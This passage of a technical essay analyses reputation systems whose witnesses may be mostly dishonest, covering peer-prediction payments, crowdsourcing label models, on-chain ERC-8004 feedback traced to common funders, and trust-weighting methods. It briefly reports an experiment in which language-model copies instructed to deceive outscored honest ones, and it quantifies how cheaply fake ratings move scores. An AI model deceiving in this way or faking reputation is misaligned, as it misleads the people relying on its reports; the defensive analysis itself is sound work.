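where C is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. With α = 0.2 and ε = 0.1, the list has at most five candidates, and the nearest is within 10.7 × C × σ of the truth. With ε = 0.5 it can have ten candidates, but the distance falls to 4.8 × C × σ. The evaluator can thus buy some accuracy with a longer list.

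Intuitively, false reports close to the honest ones can't move the answer far, and those farther away form separate clusters. A cluster can plausibly contain the honest reports only if it includes at least a share α of the witnesses, so there can be only about 1/α such clusters.

A short list also has limited accuracy. *High-Accuracy List-Decodable Mean Estimation* (Chen, Compton and colleagues, 2025) considers honest reports that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. It proves that the list length needed to get within a distance ε of the truth grows like the exponential of (log(1/α)/ε)², regardless of the number of dimensions. Halving the permitted error therefore raises the length roughly to its fourth power, so a list of ten would grow to about 10,000.

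The evaluator also needs a reliable lower bound for α. If it assumes 20 honest witnesses and there are only 15, the true labels can drop off the list. Assuming too few honest witnesses is safer but makes the list longer.

### Mirror images in crowdsourcing

Crowdsourcing projects, which pay many people to label images or texts, face the same ambiguity. A common family of models, which goes back to a 1979 paper by Dawid and Skene, estimates the true labels and each worker's accuracy together. A typical procedure starts with the majority's labels and then works much like iterative reweighting, weighting each worker by estimated accuracy. If that estimate is below one half, the weight is negative, and the worker's labels count as votes for the opposite answer. This seems ideal for handling witnesses who always invert the truth.

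The model has two solutions that fit the reports equally well. In the simplest version, a witness with accuracy a gives the true label with probability a and the false one with probability 1 − a. Flipping every true label and replacing every accuracy a with 1 − a gives the second solution. A report that was true with probability a in the first solution is false in the second, where its witness reports falsely with probability 1 − (1 − a) = a. Every report is therefore as probable as before, provided that the assumed share of good items is also flipped. Three honest witnesses with accuracy 0.9 and seven liars with accuracy 0.1 thus produce the same data as three liars and seven honest witnesses. The model can separate the two groups almost perfectly and still be unable to identify the honest one. Starting from the majority's labels usually leads to the solution in which the larger group is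 honest.

Steinhardt, Valiant and Charikar (2016), in *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents*, describe an attack that leaves more than two solutions. A group of liars copies the honest raters' behavior but shuffles the items, so one item gets the ratings meant for another. Its members agree with one another as much as honest raters do and give the same mix of high and low ratings. With α = 0.2, there is room for four such groups. Their method finds the large clusters, then has the project manager rate a few items to see which cluster is right. The number of items the manager has to rate doesn't grow with the number of raters. The liars can't adapt to the manager's ratings because those come last.

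Tests on real labels show that the standard methods can fail long before liars reach a majority. *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) added adversaries to six datasets. Majority voting and the Dawid–Skene method lost accuracy on all six with very few adversaries present. A method designed to withstand adversaries did better than both, but only until they made up about half of the workers.

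### Paying witnesses who predict one another

Another approach is to make honesty profitable, so that there are fewer lies to filter. This is difficult if nobody can check the reports. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2004) proposed peer prediction, which pays a witness according to how well its report predicts another witness's report. A customer who got good service has reason to expect that others did too, so a truthful report is the better predictor as long as the others are truthful. Honesty is then a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no witness gains by being the only one to change strategy.

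*Mechanisms for Making Crowds Truthful* (Jurca and Faltings, 2014) illustrates the method with a plumber. A good plumber satisfies 90% of customers and a bad one 15%, and 80% of plumbers are good. By Bayes' rule, the probability that another customer is satisfied is 0.87 for a satisfied customer and 0.39 for a dissatisfied one. The system compares each report with one other. Two negative reports earn $2.62 each, two positive reports earn $1.54 each, and a mismatch earns nothing.

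If the other customer is honest, a satisfied customer can expect to earn 0.87 × $1.54 = $1.34 for a positive report and 0.13 × $2.62 = $0.34 for a negative one. A dissatisfied customer can expect $1.60 for a negative report and $0.60 for a positive one. An honest report earns $1.00 more than a false one in both cases, and honest reports average $1.40 each. But if all customers always report bad work, each of them gets $2.62 per report.

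The payments fail in the same way if only a majority colludes, because they reward customers for joining the lie. Suppose seven of ten customers always report bad work, and the system picks the comparison report at random from the other nine. An honest customer who was satisfied with the work and knows about the plot expects $0.30 for telling the truth and $2.11 for lying. A liar who was satisfied with the work expects $1.86 for continuing to lie and $0.45 for switching to the truth.

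### Answers that are more common than predicted

Part of the problem is that peer prediction can reward agreement for its own sake. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, found a way to remove the advantage of popular answers. Each respondent gives an answer and also predicts how many others will give each answer. An answer then scores

ln(actual share of the answer / geometric mean of its predicted shares)

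so it does well if it is more common than people predicted. Respondents also lose points for inaccurate predictions. If everyone else is truthful, the truth has the highest expected score, even for someone who expects to be in the minority.

A related rule, the "surprisingly popular" algorithm by Prelec and colleagues, picks the answer whose share of responses exceeds its average predicted share. It can correct an honest majority that is mistaken. Suppose seven of ten customers call the freight service good and predict that 95% of customers will agree. The other three call it bad because they noticed that its prices are out of date, but they expect most people to miss this and predict that 70% will call it good. "Good" gets 70% of the answers against an average prediction of 87.5%, and "bad" gets 30% against 12.5%, so the algorithm correctly picks "bad".

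Liars can manipulate the predictions as easily as the answers. Suppose the service is good, but seven liars call it bad and predict that only 10% of customers will call it bad. The three honest customers call it good and predict 20% bad answers. "Bad" then gets 70% of the answers against an average prediction of 13%, so it is surprisingly popular and the algorithm picks it. Under the truth serum, each liar scores 1.74 for the answer and each honest customer −1.06. The liars lose more points for their predictions, but if answers and predictions count equally, each liar still totals 0.71, against −1.65 for each honest customer. *Wisdom of the Crowd Voting* (2021) notes that the surprisingly popular algorithm assumes respondents don't act strategically.

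*Incentives for Federated Learning* (2020) calculates how many adversaries one peer-prediction scheme can withstand. Participants submit classifiers, which are programs that sort data into two categories, and the scheme scores them against one another. If γ is the share of adversaries, the scheme keeps the others truthful as long as

(1 − γ)/γ > (1 − E*)/(1 − E)

where E is the sum of the truthful participants' error rates for the two categories, and E* is the same sum for the best possible classifier. If E* is 0.1 and E is 0.4, γ has to be below 0.4. The limit rises to one half only if the truthful participants are as accurate as possible.

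Recent experiments with language models mostly agree. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) scored each model's answer by how much it helped another model, the expert, predict the other participants' answers. In one test, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, and one, two or three of them were instructed to deceive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert, a single deceiver scored worse than the honest copies, but two or three deceivers scored better.

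With a much weaker expert of 360 million parameters, a participant did better on the whole by being honest, even when three of the four were deceptive, although directly comparing honest and deceptive participants' scores gave mixed results in that case. The advantage of honesty here is consistent with the two-worlds argument, because the participants wrote out their reasoning at length, which gives an expert far more information than a bare rating. Qiu and colleagues proved that their method discourages a single participant from deceiving, but left collusion as an open problem.

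### Payments that resist collusion

Jurca and Faltings looked for payments that withstand organized lying. They noticed that perfect agreement is suspicious, because even a good plumber sometimes does bad work. One of their schemes compares each report with at least three others and pays well only if it matches all but one of them. It pays a tiny amount to a witness who contradicts a unanimous group, so someone always has a reason to leave a group in which everyone says the same thing. What payments can achieve depends on who colludes and how:

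| Who colludes | What payments can achieve |
|---|---|
| All witnesses, with side payments to one another | Nothing, because the group gives whatever reports earn the most in total |
| All witnesses, using the same strategy, without side payments | Honesty can be the only equilibrium if there are at least four witnesses |
| All witnesses, with different roles that they agree on before using the service, without side payments | Some equilibria with lies always remain, but none has to be better than honesty for everyone |
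| Up to half of the witnesses, without side payments | Honesty is usually each colluder's best choice, whatever the other colluders do |
| More than half, without side payments | The previous guarantee is impossible, but honesty can still be the colluders' only equilibrium, for example with three colluders among four witnesses |
| One party that controls every account but one | Honesty can earn the party the highest total payment |

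The last row seems to contradict the two-worlds argument, since one honest witness is enough to defeat any number of false accounts, and the system doesn't have to identify that witness. The payments to these accounts add up to a score for how well their combined reports predict the one honest report. The party controlling them doesn't know what is in that report, so its best strategy is to let its accounts report what they really observed.

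These payments are expensive, however. In 5,000 randomly generated problems, protecting against colluders who made no side payments to each other cost almost nothing extra until about a third of the witnesses colluded, and then the cost grew exponentially. The cost of protecting against one party with many accounts grew exponentially once that party controlled more than half of all the accounts.

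The results also depend on strong assumptions. Whoever sets the payments has to know how common good providers are, how often each type of provider satisfies its customers, and how many witnesses collude. The other witnesses have to be honest. Most importantly, the colluders have to care more about the payments than about the effect of their lies. In the plumber example, honesty pays a dollar more than lying, which won't stop a rival who expects to gain $5 from a false report. The system could offer larger payments, but it can hardly pay several dollars for a report on a service that charges a cent per query. A witness who only wants to do harm may ignore the payments.

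Peer prediction also requires a provider to give all its customers the same quality on average. This is plausible for a web service that runs the same program for everyone. Jurca and Faltings (2011), in *Obtaining Reliable Feedback for Sanctioning Reputation Mechanisms*, contrast it with a barber, who can take care with one customer and rush the next. One customer's experience is then weak evidence about another's, and the payments no longer reward honesty. For such markets they propose a system that relies on repeat business. The provider can admit a failure and refund the customer before the customer leaves a rating. If the provider claims good service and the customer disagrees, the customer pays a small fine and the provider's reputation suffers. A customer who keeps reporting bad service despite the fines can become known for honesty, which gives the provider a reason to treat that customer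 well.

### Evidence that can break the tie

To choose between the two worlds, the evaluator needs independent evidence that the witnesses can't forge. The most direct source is its own experience with the provider. A few purchases may show which world is the real one, unless the provider treats small test orders better than large ones. Purchases from other providers that the same witnesses have rated can show which group has been accurate, although camouflage makes this test less reliable. The evaluator can also check some outcomes without buying anything. For example, if the market publishes actual freight rates a week later, anyone can compare them with the prices the service quoted.

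The evaluator may also know someone it has good reason to trust, and can extend trust from that person to others. This starting point matters because a party that opens enough accounts can manipulate any reputation function that treats all accounts symmetrically.

Other evidence has to come with the report. A payment receipt shows that a purchase took place, though not that it went well. A deposit that the witness loses if an audit finds the report false makes lying costly. Audits are especially useful with a short list of candidates. If one check shows whether a provider is good, four checks are enough to find the truth among the five candidates in the earlier example, because checking a provider on which the remaining candidates disagree eliminates at least one candidate.

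Reports can also contain reasons that others can check. In *The Consensus Trap*, five language models solve a problem by taking turns extending one line of reasoning, so a model with the right idea can correct a mistake before the group reaches an answer. This method substantially improved accuracy when most of the models were corrupted. A customer of the freight service could similarly attach the service's signed reply, which would let the evaluator check the wrong price for itself.

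## Checking whether dishonest witnesses are the majority

Independent evidence costs money, so the operator of a reputation system should first find out how many of its witnesses are likely to be lying. The scores alone can't show this, because a lying majority and an honest one can file identical reports. The operator can also check who paid for the accounts, when they acted and which providers they rated. This mainly shows whether accounts act together, which doesn't establish whether they lie, since accounts with one owner may still tell the truth and rivals who have never been in contact may all lie.

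### What the ERC-8004 registries record

Xiong and colleagues searched for such traces in the ERC-8004 registries on Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain (BSC) and Base. The registries are programs on blockchains, which are ledgers that anyone can read. The identity registry gives each AI agent an ID number and a link to a file that describes its services. The reputation registry stores feedback records, each containing the account that filed it, the agent it rates, a numerical value and up to two free-text tags such as "uptime". A record can also point to an external file with details such as a payment receipt. The standard includes a third registry for independent checks of an agent's work, but it wasn't yet running on these chains.

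The data run from the launch of the registries, in late January and early February 2026, to May 13, when the three chains had 173,473 registered agents. *AgentValve* reports more than 550,000 agent identities in blockchain-based markets by October, so the study describes an early stage.

### Tracing witnesses to a common funder

A new blockchain account, or wallet, can't file feedback until it has some of the chain's own currency to pay the transaction fee. Someone usually has to send it that currency, and the ledger shows who did so first. Xiong and colleagues used this to group witnesses:

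1. For each witness, find the account that first sent it the chain's currency.
2. If account A first funded witness B, and B first funded witness C, put B and C in one group under A.
3. If the same account first funded witnesses on different chains, merge them into one group.
4. Ignore funders that are smart contracts (programs with their own accounts), and treat them as shared infrastructure.

The check flags witnesses who share a funder in this way.

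| | Ethereum | BSC | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Witnesses | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Feedback records | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Rated providers | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Flagged share of witnesses | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Flagged share of feedback | 41.4% | 96.3% | 92.6% |
| Providers with some flagged feedback | 26.4% | 81.4% | 96.2% |
| Providers with no feedback left after its removal | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

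On Ethereum, flagged witnesses are a clear majority but filed less than half of the feedback. They filed about 2.8 records each, while the other witnesses filed about 11. On BSC, 45 flagged witnesses filed about 630 records each, and the other 31 filed about 35 each.

The relevant share depends on the scoring rule. The beta score adds up reports, so the share of feedback matters. Flagged feedback makes up 96.3% of the total on BSC and 41.4% on Ethereum. If a system instead gave every witness the same total weight, the flagged share of that weight would be 59.2% on BSC and 73.5% on Ethereum.

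A chain-wide share can also be misleading about the providers an evaluator would consider. Nearly three quarters of rated providers on Ethereum had no flagged feedback. But of the 253 that had a valid registration file and a declared service, 81% had some, and flagged records made up 61.1% of the group's feedback. For the 144 providers with both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records lowered the provider's score by a median of 15.9 points. An operator who looked only at the chain-wide share of 41.4% would probably have judged a majority filter safe, so operators have to calculate the share for each provider, or at least for the providers that people can hire.

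### How many flags could be wrong

Two witnesses with the same funder don't necessarily have the same owner. A cryptocurrency exchange may pay out many customers' withdrawals from one account, so honest strangers who opened wallets with money from that exchange would share a first funder. If the exchange uses the same address on several chains, the third step links its customers across chains as well. Users of a platform that gives each new user a funded wallet would also share a first funder.

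Xiong and colleagues guard against this only by excluding smart contracts, and they call the groups candidate campaigns. They report no error rate and no filter for exchange accounts. With such a filter, attackers could escape the check by funding each false account with a separate withdrawal from an exchange.

It is still possible to work out how bad the errors would have to be to overturn the result. Let s be the true share of coordinated witnesses, d the share of them that the check catches, and a the share of independent witnesses that it flags by mistake. The flagged share f is then

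f = d × s + a × (1 − s)

and so

s = (f − a) / (d − a)

If the check catches every coordinated witness, d is 1, and s is above one half as long as a is below 2f − 1. If the check misses some of them, s is even higher for the same f and a, so the condition still guarantees a majority.

On Base, coordinated witnesses are the majority unless the check wrongly flags more than 81% of independent ones. The limit is 47% on Ethereum and 18% on BSC. Many accounts get their first balance from an exchange, so an error rate of 47% is conceivable, and the Ethereum result is weaker than the 73.5% figure suggests. On BSC, coordinated witnesses would no longer be a majority if as few as seven of the 45 flagged witnesses were independent.

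An operator can estimate a by running the check on witnesses it knows to be independent, such as customers with verified identities. If the check flags 12 of 50 of these customers, a is about 0.24. A flagged share of 73.5% would then mean that at least 65% of witnesses are coordinated, provided the verified customers get their funds the same way other honest witnesses do.

### Templates and sweeps

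Behavior can help to separate one owner's accounts from an exchange's customers. For each group of witnesses, Xiong and colleagues compute

fan-out = number of providers rated / number of records

repeated share = 1 − (number of different witness–provider pairs / number of records)

effective number of scores = 2^H, where H = −Σ p × log₂ p

Here p is the share of the group's records that give a particular score. The effective number is 1 if every record gives the same score, and 4 if four scores are equally common. The same formula applied to tags measures how often a group reuses them.

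On Ethereum, nine wallets with a common funder filed 90 records about three providers, a fan-out of 0.033. The repeated share was 0.70, which means there were 27 different wallet-provider pairs, so each wallet must have rated all three providers. About 89% of the records gave a score of 100, and the effective number of scores was 1.7. The effective number of tags was much higher, at 17.9, so a search for repeated tags alone could have missed this group.

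The Base example shows what Xiong and colleagues call a queue sweep, a different pattern in which a group rates many providers and rarely rates the same one twice. One operator used a smart contract to fund 80 wallets, each of which gave ten agents a score of 100. After that, 79 of the wallets never made another transaction. The whole history of 56 wallets was eight transactions followed by ten ratings in a row. Customers of one exchange are unlikely to all behave like this. The funding check can miss such groups because it ignores smart contracts. Xiong and colleagues found this operator only by looking up who had triggered the payments.

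A group on BSC is harder to judge. Twenty wallets with a common funder wrote 21,863 records about 312 providers, or roughly 74% of all feedback on that chain. They filed 6,295 of these records within 24 hours, and 73.2% of the records gave a score of 70. This could be the work of someone selling reputation, but a service that automatically and repeatedly tests the same 312 providers would produce similar records. Where providers on BSC had both flagged and unflagged feedback, removing the flagged records typically raised their scores, by a median of 9.1 points, so the flagged feedback there doesn't look like simple ballot-stuffing. An evaluator should treat the 20 wallets as one witness in either case, but it needs to see outcomes to know whether that witness is honest.

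Repeated scores are weak evidence of dishonesty without other signs. Honest customers of a good service may all give it 100, and an honest program that checks whether a service is online will report the same value every time.

### Reports with no proof of interaction

Missing proof is too common in these registries to identify liars. On Ethereum, 98.7% of the records contain neither a payment proof nor a link to a task. The figure is 99.3% on Base and 100% on BSC. Some of the witnesses who left these out may be real customers.

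Payments can be checked on the ledger, whatever the witness chose to include in the feedback. On Base, 93.8% of witnesses had never sent a payment of the type that x402 uses, and they wrote 94.9% of the feedback. They may have paid from another wallet or used a free service, but they can't have bought anything through x402 from the account they rated from.

A claimed payment is not a reliable sign of honesty either. On Base, 770 records claimed a payment, and the funding check flagged 92.6% of them, the same share as for records without any evidence. Xiong and colleagues conclude that an unverified claim has no value, since a witness can enter anything.

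However, some of these witnesses may be real customers whose wallets a platform funded, in which case the funding check was wrong about them. In 669 of these records, the witness gave a payment number that matches a real transaction. In 668 of those, the money went into a single escrow account, which holds payments for many providers until they finish their work, so the transaction doesn't show whether the witness paid the provider it rated.

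Feedback on providers with no listed service is more suspicious. At the end of the study, 11,800 of the 28,592 rated agents on Base had no link to a registration file, so a customer could not use the registry to find out what they offered.

### More accounts than plausible owners

A platform that knows who registered each account can compare the number of accounts with the number of owners. *Hacking Moltbook*, by the security company Wiz, gives both numbers for Moltbook, a discussion site for AI agents that opened in January 2026. Wiz found the site's database open to anyone. The database listed about 17,000 owners for 1.5 million registered agents, or 88 agents per owner. Registration had no rate limit, so one person with a short script could have created millions of accounts.

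The ratio shows that counting accounts would greatly overstate the number of independent voices. It doesn't show how many accounts are active, or whether most owners have one agent and a few have thousands. Even 17,000 may be too high a count of people, because one person can register as several owners. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, found that only 55,932 different agents had written the posts and comments collected up to February 10, and *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026) found 175,036 up to March 29. Li also describes agents with numbered names, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2, which suggest that one operator registered them in a batch.

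Meta bought Moltbook in March, and TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook* quotes a Meta executive describing it as a registry of verified agents tied to human owners. At the end of April the site listed 2,888,068 registered agents and described 204,940, about 7%, as human-verified. These figures don't show how many people verified those agents.

A few very active accounts can matter more than many idle ones. Li found that four accounts wrote about 32% of the comments in the site's first days. When more than one of them commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds, which suggested a common script. Their comments were more varied than those of ordinary accounts, so a search for repeated text would have missed them. Almost all of this activity was on February 5, and their share of comments then fell to 0.5%. An operator that measures the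 share of coordinated reports only once may therefore get a figure that is out of date within days.

### Why a median would not be enough

In the ERC-8004 registries, even a single false report can be enough to change a provider's average. If a provider has n ratings with a mean of m, one more rating of

v = (n + 1) × τ − n × m

moves the mean to any target τ. The registry accepts values up to 10^38 in either direction, so an attacker can practically always file the rating it needs. The most-rated agent in the study had 1,552 ratings with a mean of 99.9, and one rating of about −155,000 would have reduced its score to 0.

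Suppose the system limits ratings to the range from 0 to 100. After k false ratings of 100, the mean is (n × m + 100 × k) / (n + k). For this to reach τ, the attacker needs

k ≥ n × (τ − m) / (100 − τ)

If a provider has four ratings with a mean of 80, an attacker needs 4 × 10 / 10 = 4 false ratings of 100 to raise the mean to 90. At the median fees Xiong and colleagues measured, these cost 22 cents on Ethereum, 1.7 cents on BSC and 1.1 cents on Base. If the provider has 100 ratings with the same mean, the attacker needs 100 false ones, which cost 27 cents on Base. The median provider on each chain needed only one false rating.

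Xiong and colleagues recommend replacing the plain average with a median or a trimmed mean, among other changes. Either rule would stop a single extreme rating from distorting the score, but neither works when most ratings are false. Suppose a provider has 25 false ratings of 100 and two honest ratings of 20. The false share is 92.6%, the same as the flagged share on Base. The plain average is 94, and the median is 100. A trimmed mean that removes two ratings from each end is also 100, because it discards both honest ratings. With 26 false ratings and one honest one, which matches the 96.3% on BSC, the average is 97 and the median is still 100. In both cases, the recommended rules give a score further from the honest ratings than the plain average does.

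Most rated providers on Base and BSC had only flagged feedback (24,822 on Base and 3,356 on BSC). If the flags are right, a median can improve the score only for providers with both flagged and unflagged feedback, which make up 9.4% of rated providers on Base and 3.6% on BSC. Even for these providers, it helps only if flagged ratings are the minority.

The other recommendations address this more directly. Xiong and colleagues want the registry to limit how much each witness can contribute, give more weight to scores backed by many witnesses with evidence, and tie influence to a payment or a stake. They also suggest capping the influence of each funder or group of linked accounts. Suppose the 25 false ratings in the example come from wallets with one funder. If they count as a single vote, the votes are 100, 20 and 20, and the median is 20 because the honest votes now outnumber the false one.

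Under a cap on funders, ten honest customers of the same exchange would share one vote, and a liar with two separately funded wallets could outvote them. An operator can reduce this risk by capping a group only if its members also behave alike, as the 56 wallets on Base did. If a cap or filter leaves a provider with no independent reports, the system should show that the provider has no usable feedback, so the evaluator knows to look for other evidence.

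## Weighing witnesses by one's own experience

An evaluator that has bought from other providers already has some evidence that witnesses can't forge. It may know nothing about the freight service, but if one of the witnesses also praised a map service that then failed the evaluator four times out of five, the evaluator has reason to doubt that witness. The procedure has four steps:

1. Find providers that both the evaluator and the witness have dealt with.
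2. Compare the witness's reports on them with the evaluator's own results.
3. Turn the agreement into a trust value between 0 and 1.
4. Use this value to discount the witness's report on the new provider.

The comparison involves only two records, so a witness's trust value doesn't depend on how many other witnesses lie. In *TRAVOS*, Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006) describe a case where this independence is essential. If nobody has dealt with a provider yet, only agents with a reason to lie offer testimony about it.

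### TRAVOS

TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into bins, for example five bins of width 0.2. Suppose a witness reports nine good interactions and one bad one with the freight service. The beta score is 0.83, which falls in the top bin. The evaluator now looks up the earlier occasions on which this witness gave a report in the top bin and the evaluator then dealt with the provider in question. If s of those dealings succeeded and f failed, the witness's accuracy is

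ρ = share of a beta distribution with parameters s + 1 and f + 1 that lies inside the bin

ρ is 0.68 with nine successes and one failure, and about 0.00002 with two successes and eight failures. If the evaluator has no earlier dealings to check, the distribution is flat and ρ equals the width of the bin, 0.2.

The next step moves the report towards a state of no information. A flat distribution has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.289, so

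adjusted mean = 0.5 + ρ × (reported mean − 0.5)

adjusted standard deviation = 0.289 + ρ × (reported standard deviation − 0.289)

The evaluator finds the beta distribution with this mean and standard deviation, subtracts 1 from each of its parameters, and adds the resulting counts to its pool. Inflated reports lose the most:

| Evaluator's results after similar reports | ρ | 9 good and 1 bad count as | 900 good and 100 bad count as |
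|---|---|---|---|
| 9 successes in 10 | 0.68 | 3.7 good, 0.8 bad | 12.0 good, 2.9 bad |
| None | 0.20 | 0.6 good, 0.2 bad | 1.0 good, 0.5 bad |
| 2 successes in 10 | 0.00 | 0 | 0 |

A new account that claims a thousand interactions therefore counts for about one and a half.

Teacy and colleagues tested the model in 2006 on 101 simulated providers and 20 witnesses, of whom none, half or all lied. The liars reversed their scores, so that 0.9 became 0.1. With half the witnesses lying, testimony still made the estimates better than a constant guess of 0.5. When all of them lied, the estimates were worse than that guess but improved as the evaluator gained experience of the witnesses. Discounting can then do no better than return the estimates to 0.5, because there are no honest reports to recover. The tests did not include a lying majority with an honest minority.

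### Private and public trust

Zhang and Cohen (2006), in *Trusting Advice from Other Buyers in E-Marketplaces*, proposed a method for markets with a central server that stores everyone's ratings. It divides time into short windows. Within each window, the server takes the evaluator's latest rating of a provider, good or bad, and pairs it with the witness's last rating of that provider before it. A witness that files a hundred ratings in one window still contributes only one pair. The private trust in the witness is a beta score:

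private trust = (matching pairs + 1) / (all pairs + 2)

Public trust has the same form, but it counts how many of the witness's ratings agreed with the majority at the time. The method combines the two:

trust = w × private trust + (1 − w) × public trust

The weight w is the number of pairs divided by N, capped at 1. N is calculated with the same formula as the number of dealings an evaluator needs with a provider, so it depends on the tolerated error ε and the confidence level.

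Until an evaluator has N pairs with a witness, then, part of its trust depends on majority opinion, and with no pairs all of it does. A worked example in Zhang and Cohen's *A Personalized Approach to Address Unfair Ratings in Multiagent Reputation Systems* shows how much this matters when most ratings are false. One witness has matched the evaluator in all 15 of their pairs, and another has contradicted it in all 15. Their private trust is 0.94 and 0.06, but their public trust is 0.04 and 0.96. At a confidence of 80%, the combined values are:

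| Tolerated error ε | Pairs needed, N | Weight w | Trust in the honest witness | Trust in the liar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 115 | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.84 |
| 0.20 | 29 | 0.52 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 0.25 | 19 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

Zhang and Cohen present this as evidence that the method copes with an unfair majority, but the first row shows the opposite. An evaluator that requires a small error waits longer before relying on its own experience, and trusts the liar in the meantime. With these records, the honest witness scores higher than the liar only if w is above 0.51.

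They also simulated a market with 100 providers and 80 witnesses, 60% of them dishonest. The combined trust in a dishonest witness fell as it lied more, whereas public trust alone began to rise once more than 60% of the dishonest witnesses' ratings were false. The evaluator had already rated 80 of the 100 providers, a share few real evaluators reach. Each witness had also rated 80, so the evaluator and each witness had rated about 64 of the same providers.

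In a 2011 version, Zhang added a forgetting factor, which lets the evaluator pair ratings from different windows at a reduced weight. He also noted that an evaluator that suspects the majority can set w to 1 and ignore public trust. This removes the bias towards liars, but a witness with no paired ratings then gets a private trust of 0.5, the same as every other stranger.

### iCLUB

Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2012), in *An Integrated Clustering-Based Approach to Filtering Unfair Multi-Nominal Testimonies*, developed iCLUB for ratings with more than two levels. It keeps or drops whole testimonies instead of discounting them. If the evaluator has dealt with the provider at least ten times, iCLUB uses its local part:

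1. Turn each record into shares, so that 2 ratings of four stars and 8 of five stars become (0, 0, 0, 0.2, 0.8).
2. Put any two records closer than a set radius, such as 0.3, into the same cluster, and keep extending the cluster from each new member.
3. Keep the witnesses in the evaluator's own cluster and drop the rest.

In an example with ten witnesses, eight gave a poor provider mostly five stars. The evaluator's own 29 ratings were all between one and three stars, so iCLUB clustered it with only the two honest witnesses and kept those two.

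In simulations, a radius of 0.3 to 0.5 usually worked. Smaller values tended to exclude honest witnesses with short records, and larger ones let in liars. Witnesses who shifted their ratings by a single star were hard to detect at any radius. Because clusters grow from member to member, liars could also join the honest cluster through a chain of accounts with intermediate ratings. With good-or-bad ratings, a radius of 0.3 links records whose success shares differ by up to 0.21. If the honest witnesses report 0.9 and the liars 0.1, three extra accounts that report 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 would join everyone into one cluster.

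When the evaluator has had fewer than ten dealings with a provider, iCLUB uses its global part. It runs the local test on every other provider the evaluator knows and lists the witnesses who passed every test. It then clusters the reports on the new provider and keeps the cluster with the most listed witnesses. In another example, witnesses 8, 9 and 10 are on the list. The reports on the new provider form two clusters, one with witnesses 5 and 8 and one with the other eight. iCLUB keeps the second cluster because it contains two listed witnesses and the first contains only one. This drops witness 8, who has been honest so far but is lying this time, and readmits several witnesses who lied about other providers.

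If the list is empty, iCLUB keeps the largest cluster, which is the majority rule again. A newcomer's list is always empty, and an experienced evaluator's can be too, because a witness must pass every test to stay on it. An honest witness with a 90% chance of passing each test has a 35% chance of passing ten and a 12% chance of passing twenty. A witness that hasn't rated all of the providers can't pass. Requiring agreement on most shared providers instead of all of them would be more practical in a large market.

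Liu and colleagues simulated 100 witnesses and an evaluator that had made 200 purchases from nine other providers. When each witness either always lied or never did, the global part worked with 10% to 90% liars. When a new random set of witnesses lied about each provider, the global part did little better than guessing once more than half the witnesses lied. The evaluator could still recover by buying from the new provider. With 60% liars, about 12 purchases let the local part separate liars from honest witnesses almost perfectly.

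### Comparing reports with current beliefs or later outcomes

The local part of iCLUB is one of a group of methods that screen a report against what the evaluator already believes about the same provider. Weng, Miao and Goh proposed an earlier one in 2006. As Liu and colleagues describe it, the method uses entropy, a measure of how mixed a set of ratings is, to assign a quality to the evaluator's ratings and to the witness's, and discards the witness's ratings if the two qualities differ too much. Entropy does not depend on which outcome is more common. Nine good ratings and one bad have the same entropy, 0.47 bits, as one good and nine bad. A liar that exactly reverses the truth would therefore pass the screen, while an honest witness with a somewhat different mix might fail. Such a screen should also compare success rates.

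Screening testimony against current beliefs always requires the evaluator to have its own record with the provider in question. If that record is short, bad luck can distort it. If a provider succeeds 90% of the time, the first purchase still has a 10% chance of failing, and an evaluator that judges the provider by that failure alone will reject the honest witnesses.

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt, in *On Handling Inaccurate Witness Reports*, chose in 2005 to wait for the next outcome instead. Ratings run from −1 to 1. After each purchase, the evaluator compares its own rating of the result with what each witness had reported and gives the witness a credibility rating:

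1 − difference, if the difference is below a tolerance

−1, if it is not

The witness's credibility is an average of these ratings in which recent ones count more, and a witness whose credibility is zero or less gets no weight. New witnesses start at 0.5 unless the operator changes this default. In simulations where every witness exaggerated, evaluators did well at first because the best providers still had the highest ratings. Their results then got worse as they learned how good those providers really were and tried others whose exaggerated ratings now looked better. Eventually they recognized the reports as false and relied on their own experience instead.

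### Why mild discounting is not enough

Even if an evaluator trusts every honest witness more than every liar, it can still choose the wrong provider. Zhang gives an example with 14 liars, each with a trust value of 0.4, and six honest witnesses at 0.6. Each witness has rated an honest provider and a dishonest one once, and the evaluator multiplies each rating by the trust value before it computes the beta score. The six true ratings of the honest provider add up to 6 × 0.6 = 3.6, and the 14 false ones to 14 × 0.4 = 5.6:

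honest provider = (3.6 + 1) / (3.6 + 5.6 + 2) = 0.41

dishonest provider = (5.6 + 1) / (3.6 + 5.6 + 2) = 0.59

If the trust values are 0.1 and 0.9, the totals are 5.4 and 1.4. The honest provider then scores 0.73 and the dishonest one 0.27.

To find the general condition, let H be the number of honest witnesses and D the number of liars, with average trust values of h and d. The honest provider's score minus the dishonest provider's is

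(H × h − D × d) / (H × h + D × d + 2)

This is positive only if H × h is greater than D × d, or in other words if

h / d > D / H

With 14 liars and six honest witnesses, the evaluator has to trust an honest witness more than 2.33 times as much as a liar. In the first example the ratio is only 1.5. If witnesses file different numbers of ratings, the evaluator has to multiply each witness's trust value by that witness's number of ratings before adding the values up.

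The condition also shows how much shared experience an evaluator needs. Suppose honest witnesses match the evaluator's ratings with probability a, and liars match them with probability 1 − a. After k shared ratings, private trust averages (ka + 1) / (k + 2) for an honest witness and (k(1 − a) + 1) / (k + 2) for a liar. With R = D/H, the ratio of these averages exceeds R when

k > (R − 1) / (a − R(1 − a))

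provided that a / (1 − a) is greater than R. Otherwise, no number of shared ratings is enough.

| Share of liars | Trust ratio needed | Shared ratings per witness if a = 0.90 | If a = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 1 | 1 |
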